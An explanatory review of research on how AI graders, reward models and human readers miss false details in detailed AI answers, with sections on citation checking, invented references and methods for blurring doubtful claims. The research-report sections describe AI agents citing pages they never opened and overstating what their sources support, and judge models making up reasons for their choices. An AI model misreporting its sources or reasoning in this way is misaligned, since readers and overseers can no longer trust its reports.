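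*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex answers were. Assertiveness affected how people annotated errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Assertive wording can be vague, as in "he was definitely born in the nineteenth century", but an exact date with no hedge is both assertive and specific. Some guidelines, mentioned earlier, make this problem worse by telling annotators to prefer the more specific answer.

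People can miss a false detail even when someone points to it. To test AI graders, Son, Ko and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, 2024) had an annotator insert false information into 88 good answers to questions mostly about Korean culture. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers dropped 34 answers (39%) because at least one reviewer hadn't recognised the falsehood. Some of those alterations may have been debatable rather than plainly false, but the reviewers had an easier task than a grader, who has to find the suspicious passage first.

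Human graders do better with a reference answer, permission to look things up and a narrow question. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave two annotators all three. The annotators judged whether short answers contained anything false, and their agreement on 300 answers was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They could still have missed the same errors, but they were at least applying the same standard, which Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators often weren't.

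### Planting errors in good answers

Language models, called judges in this role, now do most large-scale grading. Researchers can test what a judge misses by adding one error to a good answer and seeing whether the score drops. Because they know where the error is, they don't need to check whether everything else in the answer is true.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a large scale. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and then altered them, for example by changing 1987 to 1887 or adding a false fact that fitted the topic. Graduate students checked that each altered answer deserved a lower score. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the original and altered answers separately, under five sets of instructions.

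| Instructions to the judge | Altered numbers missed | Added false facts missed | Score fell after any factual error | Score changed after a harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 70% | 65% | 33% | 17% |
| Explain, then score | 59% | 56% | 46% | 29% |
| Use a general rubric | 77% | 74% | 27% | 4% |
| Look for fabricated content | 76% | 75% | 26% | 4% |
| Look for fabricated content, with a rubric | 80% | 78% | 24% | 3% |

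GPT-4 Turbo left at least 56% of added false facts unpenalised, and these are the errors most like a false detail. Telling the model to look for fabricated content didn't help.

The last column casts doubt on Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that simpler instructions work better than rubrics. With the "explain, then score" instructions, the judge also changed its score for 29% of answers that the researchers had only reworded, so much of its apparent success at catching errors may have been random variation. Scores were far steadier with the rubric, so a drop was more likely to indicate an error, but most errors still produced no drop.

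A judge can also notice an error and decide that it isn't worth a point. The rubrics had only three possible scores, so losing a point may be too large a penalty for one wrong year in a page of text. A five-point scale helped slightly. Doddapaneni and colleagues also searched the judge's explanations for errors mentioned without lowering the score. They found some, but most of the planted errors neither lowered the score nor appeared in the explanation.

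The judge caught many more factual errors when it was shown the original answer as a reference. GPT-4 Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors, but it also refused full marks to 37% of the harmless rewordings. Llama 3 70B, an open model, gave full marks to just 1% of the answers with factual errors, but it marked down nearly everything, including 87% of the harmless rewordings.

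Son and colleagues' test shows how much the size of the error matters. They kept the 54 altered answers in which all three reviewers had recognised the falsehood, gave them to two leading 2024 models, and checked whether the models' feedback identified it.

| Size of the alteration | Answers | GPT-4o noticed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
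| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

A false detail is usually a word or a number, and the models together noticed only one of the 34 changes that small. The answers were in Korean and often about Korean culture, so the models might have done better on more familiar subjects.

When the judges could compare the altered answer with the original, GPT-4o identified 26 of the 54 errors and Claude identified 32. Such comparisons are less helpful in practice, because two answers rarely differ in only one fact. GPT-4o also made up reasons for its choice in 13 cases, and Claude did so in 16.

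Son and colleagues gave the same pairs to two *reward models*, which output a score without an explanation and often serve as the grader in training. One scored the true version higher in only 43% of pairs, and the other in only 39%. With 54 pairs, these results could be due to chance rather than a real tendency to score false versions higher, but they give no evidence that the reward models could detect the errors.

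Low catch rates matter most when a grader also likes detail. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 points for every extra detail and deducts 1 point for each one that it recognises as false. If it catches a share $c$ of false details, adding a detail with probability $q$ of being false raises the expected score when

$$q < \frac{0.2}{c}.$$

A grader that caught every false detail would discourage any detail with more than a 20% chance of being false. If the grader catches 44% of false details, as GPT-4 Turbo did at best with added facts, that limit rises to 45%. At Son and colleagues' overall catch rate of 17%, adding any detail raises the expected score, even if the detail is certain to be false. The bonus for each detail and the deduction for each caught error are invented, but any grader that rewards detail will tolerate more false details as its catch rate falls.

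### Errors that a rubric doesn't cover

Doddapaneni and colleagues used general rubrics in their test. Many benchmarks instead have a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer should contain. A rubric for "Who was Albert Einstein?" might give one point each for his profession, his birth year, the Nobel Prize and the theory of relativity.

An answer that gives Einstein's birthday as 10 March 1879 earns the point for the year, because nothing on the list concerns the day. Suppose one longer answer makes three of the four points, and another makes the same three and adds ten details. Three of those details are false, but one mentions relativity, the fourth point on the list. The second answer therefore scores higher, four points to three.

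If a grader checks only the points listed in a rubric, extra claims can raise the score but never lower it. The rubric's writer can add deductions for likely mistakes, such as confusing the date of the prize, but can't predict that a model will invent an honorary degree. A deduction for "any false statement" would cover the degree, but the grader would have to find the false statement unaided, which the 2024 judges did badly. A deduction for length, like the one OpenAI applies on its health benchmarks, reduces the benefit of padding, but it penalizes true details as much as false ones.

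### When a true detail counts as an error

A short reference answer leaves the same gap, and a strict judge may fill it by rejecting everything that the reference doesn't mention. Valjakka and colleagues separate two standards that researchers often mix up. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer contains a hallucination if the reference fails to support any of its claims. Under *factual correctness*, it contains one only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is false. If the question is when Einstein was born and the reference answer is "1879", the two standards give these results:

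| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Sound | Sound |
| 14 March 1879 | Hallucination | Sound |
| 10 March 1879 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| 1880 | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The first standard gives the same label to a correct birthday and an incorrect one. A judge that follows it will catch many false details, but only because it flags details in general.

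Valjakka and colleagues tested seven AI judges on 900 answers, which three small open models gave to 300 questions from three common test sets. A human annotator labelled every answer for factual correctness and found something false in 401 of them. The judges labelled the same answers, using a prompt for each standard. The percentages below combine the published counts for the three answering models. A false alarm is a sound answer that the judge called a hallucination.

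| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | Errors missed, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, correctness prompt | Errors missed, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed almost no false answers but rejected three quarters of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same prompt much more leniently. With the correctness prompt, the two models behaved similarly and missed 12% to 14% of the false answers.

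That is far better than the 2024 results, but the tests are not equivalent. These judges always had a reference answer, and many of the false answers were wrong about the main point, which is easy to spot with a reference. The published counts don't separate those answers from ones that were wrong only in a detail. Short references seldom cover the details, so the judges probably missed more than 12% to 14% of the false details.

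Valjakka and colleagues also tested seven judges on six simple cases with planted errors, including a correct answer with a false detail added. All seven passed every case. But one of them, Llama 3 8B, missed 65% of the false answers in the main test, so passing simple cases is weak evidence that a judge will do well on realistic ones.

Judges were less reliable on longer answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Having four or five times as many claims in an answer would produce about this increase if the judge and the annotator disagreed at a constant rate per claim. Some of the disagreements may also be due to the annotator's mistakes.

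### Cutting the extra detail

Valjakka and colleagues then tested directly whether extra detail causes false alarms. They took 140 answers that both human annotators had judged sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question, without rewording what remained. People checked the results and rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16.

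One question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer was "Melbourne". The full answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled the full answer a hallucination but not the shortened one.

Across the 138 pairs, the judge wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. In 45 pairs it flagged only the full answer, and in 4 it flagged only the shortened one. Every answer was sound at both lengths, so the 30-point difference was due entirely to the judge's errors. A researcher who used this judge to compare long and short answers could have wrongly concluded that shortening answers prevents hallucinations.

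The prompt caused most of the false alarms. In a separate run on all 900 answers, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 53% of the sound answers with the faithfulness prompt and 11% with the correctness prompt. Adding numbered rules and a decision tree to the faithfulness prompt raised the rate to 64%. However, the judge missed 60 of the 401 false answers with the correctness prompt, compared with 13 with the faithfulness prompt.

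### Does length predict errors or only labels?

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the length of an answer helps predict whether a benchmark labels it a hallucination. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B questions from three standard sets, with five example answers to show the expected format, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. On the AUC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, length alone scored 0.67 for Llama's answers and 0.69 for Mistral's. Semantic entropy, an established method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.77 and 0.73. Scores from some other detection methods correlated strongly with length, so those methods may partly have been measuring length.

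With one popular kind of label, the link to length is built in. ROUGE-L compares the words of an answer with those of the reference, and researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose that the reference has $r$ words, the answer has $n$ words, and the answer contains the whole reference. Then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2r}{n+r}.$$

If the reference answer is "1879", the correct seven-word answer "He was born in Ulm in 1879" scores 2/8, or 0.25, so it counts as a hallucination. Any correct answer about six or more times as long as the reference will fail. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, adding no new information, a detection score on one question set rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

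GPT-4o-mini's labels are better, but they are also sometimes wrong. The researchers compared them with human labels for 200 answers, and people judged that about 26% of the answers it had labelled hallucinations were correct. If those false alarms fell mainly on longer answers, as they did in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment, length would predict the labels even if it were unrelated to accuracy.

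A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the answers are short, half are long, and half of each group are false. Also suppose the judge catches every false answer but, using Valjakka and colleagues' figures, rejects 23% of the sound short answers and 53% of the sound long ones. About 28% of its hallucination labels would then be wrong, close to the 26% in the human check. Length would predict the labels with an AUC of 0.59, even though the same share of short and long answers are false.

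On these assumptions, the judge accounts for roughly half of the gap between guessing (0.5) and the measured 0.67 to 0.69, though the true share could be well below that. The 200 answers in the human check included many on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE-L disagreed, so GPT-4o-mini's labels were probably more accurate overall than in that sample. Its prompt in the check also differed from the one Valjakka and colleagues used. The labels also counted refusals as hallucinations, which could have strengthened the link between length and hallucination because a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date.

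The remaining link doesn't necessarily mean that extra length causes errors. The prompt asked for concise answers, so a model that knew the answer could give it briefly, while one that didn't might write more to avoid the part it didn't know. Human labels also show that longer answers aren't always worse, and that the difficulty of the questions mattered far more than the length of the answers. In Valjakka and colleagues' data, 65% of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, hit the length limit, and people found something false in 31% of answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, only 13% of answers hit the limit, but people found something false in 72% of answers.

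Zhao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's biographies is less vulnerable to this problem, because their checker searched Wikipedia and the web instead of relying on a one-line reference. But they measured a fall in precision of only four points. Even if claims in the longer biographies were true just as often as those in the shorter ones, the checker could have produced the whole fall by wrongly rejecting about four more of every hundred true claims in the longer ones. An error of that size is possible, since the checker disagreed with human annotators on about one claim in nine.

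Grader errors are much less likely to explain the increase in the *number* of false claims, because most of that increase came from the longer biographies making more claims.

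## Are more informative answers harder to check?

A wrong birth date is easier to refute than a vague claim about someone's charm, so detail can help a careful reader find errors. But even easily checked claims may come without a source, and readers may not open the sources that are given. Checking a detailed answer also takes longer because it contains more claims.

### What a citation has to support

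By 2023, several chatbots were searching the web and attaching links to their sentences. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) judged those links with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's sentences about the world whose citations fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts towards precision if the sentence's citations support all of it together but none does alone.

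Here is how three sentences about Einstein would score:

| Sentence | Sources attached | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in Ulm in 1879. | One page that gives the town, one that gives the year | Yes |
| He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. | A page about a different prize | No |
| He died in Princeton in 1955. | None | No |

Recall is 1/3. Precision is 2/3, because both sources for the first sentence count and the source for the second doesn't. Liu and colleagues stress that verifiability is different from factuality. All three sentences here are true, so low scores don't imply false claims, and a false date can have perfect support if its source is wrong.

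They had people judge the answers of four systems to 1,450 questions. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%.

| System, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The system with the least precise citations received the highest usefulness rating, and the correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96. That correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from only the four rows above and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points.

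Liu and colleagues attribute this to some systems copying more than others. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate sentences about biological evolution.

### From quotation to free synthesis

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested this explanation more directly by keeping the sources the same and changing how freely GPT-4 used them. In the most restricted version, the user got only a list of excerpts. GPT-4 also wrote an answer made almost entirely of quotations, and revised it in three ways: paraphrasing everything, condensing and combining the quotations without adding anything, and adding new information.

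One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four sentences about the films and their directors, and the reader had to work out whether the countries matched. The condensed answer began with "No" and gave each director's nationality.

Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that could find sources after writing an answer, the 2024 version of Google's Gemini and GPT-4 with a separate citation tool. The percentages below come from their published counts of unsupported sentences.

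| Type of answer | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 1.2 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 1.3 |
| Condensed | 85% | 1.9 |
| With added information | 76% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, sources found afterwards | 43% | 3.1 |
| Gemini | 17% | 1.0 |

Most of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation at all.

Annotators found the freer answers more useful. The reported gain is as much as 200%, but the ratings ran only from 1 to 3, so this probably means the average doubled. The freer answers also took longer to check. Paraphrasing the quotations added over 40% to the time per sentence, and sentences from GPT-4 with the citation tool took about three times as long as quoted ones. A reader only has to make sure that a quotation isn't out of context, but checking a paraphrase also requires comparing its meaning with the source's.

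The condensed answers were among the most useful, even though they contained only 776 sentences in total, compared with 1,381 in the quoted answers. Readers liked them partly because they left things out, so the trade-off isn't quite between detail and ease of checking. Each sentence was harder to check, but there were fewer of them, and checking a whole answer took about as long as checking a quoted one, or somewhat longer.

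### Research reports in 2026

Current assistants can search for many minutes and return a long report with many links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and had an AI judge compare the sentences that had citations with the linked pages. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases.

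All but one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links worked and 94% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 48% of its cited facts were supported. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject still hasn't checked whether the page supports the claim.

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
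|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. But the scoring may exaggerate the problem. The judge failed a fact if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so many of the failed facts may be true. And when a citation came at the end of a passage, the method applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including ones the model may not have based on that source. The figures suggest that a reader who follows the links will often fail to find the fact, but they don't measure how often the facts are wrong.

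A chatbot that gives more links isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots averaged between 1.3 and 4.0 links per answer to news questions, but how often a chatbot cited sources didn't predict its accuracy. Asking for changes can also make a report worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a report.

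A reader can check a citation, find that it supports the claim, and still miss an error. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions in AI-written reports that were stronger than the reports' sources supported as a whole. One report concluded that generating images by predicting them piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, looked more promising than the established approach. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the newer system's images, but the same paper included a test on which the older system scored higher.

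On one set of questions, an AI judge rated 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions as materially too strong, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The exact shares depend on how strict the judge is, because the method includes an agent that looks for evidence against each conclusion, and a determined critic can find some qualification to almost any claim. Longer reports from the same system were only slightly more likely to overstate their conclusions, and the link wasn't statistically significant for any one system.

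The systems hadn't always read their sources either. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the models, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### A budget for checking

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, three of them false, and each check takes three minutes. Checking everything takes five hours. If a reader picks ten claims at random, the chance of finding at least one of the false ones is

$$1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 27\%.$$

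| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | 27% | 0.07% |
| 25 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 58% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 100% | 100% |

So a reader who spends half an hour checking a random tenth of the report will usually find no errors, and could easily conclude that the report has none.

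Now suppose the report is twice as long and equally accurate, with 200 claims and six false ones. A reader with the same half hour still checks ten claims and finds 0.3 false ones on average, but the average number missed rises from 2.7 to 5.7. Extra detail therefore adds unnoticed errors even if it is as reliable as the rest, unless the reader spends more time checking.

Three minutes per check is a guess. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes to rate a whole cited answer, but those answers were short and the annotators already had the links. Checking a birth date takes less than three minutes, while checking whether a conclusion overstates the findings of ten papers could take an afternoon. The calculation also assumes that every check is correct.

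Readers can do better than chance by checking the claims that matter most to them or the ones that look odd. Specificity also helps. If the claims are exact enough to check in one minute instead of three, a reader can check 30 of them in the same half hour, and the chance of finding at least one of three errors in the 100-claim report rises to 66%.

### How often people open the sources

Most people seem to check far less than a tenth. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of Google users, with search pages collected in April 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

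Many of those searches were probably for things that nobody would bother to verify, such as a shop's opening hours. And Google may show summaries for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference between 8% and 15%.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students more reason to check by asking them to study answers from nine assistants and evaluate their accuracy. The students still rarely used the references, which the instructions didn't mention. They clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any assistant, and hovered over about 22%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants, but the low rates fit Kim and colleagues' larger experiment, where most participants never clicked on a source. Sources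 did, however, affect how much participants in that experiment relied on the answers.

### References to papers that don't exist

An invented reference should be about the easiest false detail to catch, because a search for the title usually shows whether the work exists. Authors, editors and reviewers all have a chance to search before publication, so how often invented references appear in published work is a good test of how much checking people do.

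In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works never turn up in such a search, so the researchers counted only the excess over the share of titles missing before ChatGPT. They estimated that by August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, were invented, as were 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across PubMed Central, SSRN and two other archives.

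Peer review caught few of the invented references. When the researchers followed biology preprints containing them into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Most affected papers had only a few among many real ones, so a spot check could easily miss them.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit in *The Lancet* found a far lower rate of invented references than Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references across 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. At the end of 2025, there were about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' rate is equivalent to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, assuming about 51 references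 per paper.

The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, and invented references often have none. The audit also measured how many of its flagged references were fake (91%), but not how many fakes it missed, as *Practical Neurology* notes. The larger figure also has a weakness because it attributes the whole rise in missing titles to AI. Neither audit can prove that a model invented any particular reference, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) lists paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes.

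Computer science papers also contain invented references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection tools, found 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that these papers were about 1% of those scanned and that three to five experts had reviewed each one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. Reviewers may not have tried to check these references, since their main job is to judge the research. Corrections are also slow. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

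### Courts and consultants

Professional review has failed in the same way. In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented case citations. Its lawyers hadn't followed the firm's rules for using AI, and a second review also missed the errors (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*). According to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, opposing lawyers found the errors, and the list of corrections ran to three pages.

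The consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded its fee of about $290,000 for a 237-page report for the Australian government. A researcher outside the project had spotted that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte said that human experts had reviewed the final content, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*.

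In both cases, the people who found the errors hadn't written or approved the document. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every cited case, but few readers of an ordinary chatbot answer have someone with a similar reason to check it for them.

The largest collection of caught cases is a database by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. It held 2,334 court cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell that year from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin credits largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks the total isn't very large, all things considered.

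A count like this doesn't give an error rate, because it depends not only on how many filings contain invented cases but also on how often someone checks and whether the court mentions the problem in a decision. If judges and lawyers began checking twice as many filings, the count could double with no change in the filings. The total also doesn't show how many filings used AI and had no errors. The fall during 2026 is better evidence, because lawyers have probably become more suspicious of citations, but the counts for recent quarters may still rise as more decisions come to light.

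Software can now do much of this checking. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools that compare citations with court records, and the two large audits show that a program can look up millions of references. Time therefore no longer limits checks for references that don't exist. Software doesn't help much when a real paper or case doesn't support the claim, because someone still has to read the source. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe this kind of error as more common and harder to detect.

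## Can a model leave out or blur only the details it is unsure of?

Readers can't check every claim in a long answer, but a model could sort its claims by how confident it is in them. If its confidence is even a rough guide to which details are false, it can leave out or blur the doubtful ones and keep most of the answer unchanged.

### Four ways to treat a doubtful date

Suppose a model is sure that Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879 but unsure of the day. Its draft gives 10 March, and it could respond to its doubt in four ways:

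| Response | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Abstain | I can't give you a reliable biography of Einstein. |
| Delete the claim | Einstein was born in Ulm. |
| Hedge | Einstein was born in Ulm, probably on 10 March 1879. |
| Coarsen | Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. |

If a biography gets the day of one date wrong but the year right, abstaining discards the whole biography. Deleting the date also removes the correct year, and hedging keeps the false day with a warning attached. Only coarsening, which makes the date less specific, removes the false day and keeps the rest.

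A hedge has the advantage of giving the reader a date to look up, but hedges are hard to interpret. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) points out that nobody knows exactly what probability "likely" means. Even "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is, which can differ from how often such answers are right. Software that uses the answer also needs a way to handle "probably", whereas it can treat "1879" like any other claim.

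### Selective Abstraction, step by step

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv built a procedure for coarsening long answers, called Selective Abstraction, in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into claims, about 50 for a typical biography.
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions and rates those too.
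5. A program keeps the most specific version with a rating above the threshold. If there isn't one, it drops the claim.
6. The model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

For Einstein's birthday, the ratings might be 60 for "10 March 1879", 82 for "March 1879" and 97 for "1879". A threshold of 90 would give "1879", a threshold of 75 would give "March 1879", and a threshold of 50 would keep the false date, "10 March 1879".

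The researchers checked 582 coarsening steps by hand, and in 96.2% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

To measure how much an edited answer still tells the reader, they ask how far each claim narrows the possibilities. If $E$ is the set of all things of the same type as the claim's subject, and $E_c$ is the set of those that fit claim $c$, its information is

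$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}.$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives

$$I(\text{born in London}) = 1 - \frac{9.92}{16.33} \approx 0.39, \qquad I(\text{born in England}) = 1 - \frac{11.82}{16.33} \approx 0.28.$$

Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the birthplace keeps none.

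The measure is rough because the counts cover only people with a Wikidata entry. When a person independently estimated the counts for 100 claims, the two information scores differed by less than 0.05 for half the claims and by 0.11 on average. The measure also gives a false birthplace as much credit for information as a true one, so removing or blurring a false claim can lower an answer's score even though it helps the reader.

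### The risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of the original answer's information that remains after editing. *Risk* is the share of the remaining claims that evidence doesn't support, or one minus factual precision. One of the published examples is an answer about the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, written by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25.9% |
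| 90 | 83.3% | 13.7% |
| 98 | 47.5% | 5.6% |

The first step nearly halved the risk and removed a sixth of the information, while the second removed much more information and reduced the risk by less. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. A lower curve is better because it means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. The area under the curve summarizes the whole curve in one number.

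Goren and colleagues compared the areas for coarsening and deletion, using the same confidence ratings for both. They tested five models on 183 biographies from FActScore and 76 questions from LongFact. The table shows the areas multiplied by 100.

| Model | FActScore, deletion → coarsening | Reduction | LongFact, deletion → coarsening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 → 7.5 | 35.6% | 14.0 → 12.5 | 10.7% |
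| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 44.6 | 26.3% | 36.4 → 29.0 | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 → 59.0 | 16.8% | 32.4 → 27.9 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 → 40.3 | 14.2% | 15.8 → 14.0 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 → 41.1 | 10.5% | 30.3 → 27.3 | 9.9% |
| Average | 47.2 → 38.5 | 20.68% | 25.8 → 22.1 | 13.24% |

Coarsening did better than deletion for every model on both sets of questions, probably because deleting a claim removes all of its information. To keep the same coverage, deletion therefore has to leave more of the doubtful claims unchanged. But the percentages are relative. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage on biographies because its risk was already low, and the open models still made many unsupported claims after editing.

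Coarsening itself seems to matter more than the ordered series of coarser versions. Selective Abstraction's area was on average only 7% smaller on FActScore and 8% smaller on LongFact than when the models rewrote each doubtful claim freely. Asking the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked much less well, leaving risk about 12 percentage points higher on FActScore and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage. DRAG, which keeps what several sampled answers have in common, did even worse.

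### Are the blurred answers more useful?

An answer can have fewer errors and still be less helpful, so Goren and colleagues compared 100 edited answers with the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair three times without knowing which answer was edited, and could consult up to two web sources per pair. By majority, it preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person judged only 30 of the pairs, and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25.

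The results differed sharply between models. The judges preferred the edited answers 55 to 9 for the four open models, but preferred the originals 12 to 3 for GPT-5.2. In many of those 12 pairs, they found both versions about equally correct, and the original was more specific or more complete. So blurring helped answers with many errors, but mostly removed useful detail from answers with few.

Ordinary readers might like the edited answers less than these judges did. Judges who look facts up can give credit for the removal of an error, but readers who never noticed the error would see only that the answer had become vaguer.

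### Checking claims against evidence

Selective Abstraction relies on the model's own confidence. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues instead score each claim against the evidence available for the question. Their method, meant for AI agents, keeps the claim, replaces it with one less specific version, or omits it. They tested it on GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact questions. The table's last column is calculated from the first two.

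| Treatment | Claims shown | Share supported | Unsupported claims shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 901 |
| Withhold doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 129 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 133 |
| Coarsen, or delete if necessary | 11,085 | 98.7% | 150 |

Deletion alone produced most of the improvement. The published scores imply that the coarsening method left about 10,820 claims unchanged, nearly the same number as deletion did, and coarsened about 260 others. It therefore kept, in vaguer form, roughly three in ten of the claims that deletion would have removed. Of the 262 claims it kept beyond those deletion kept, about 245 had support.

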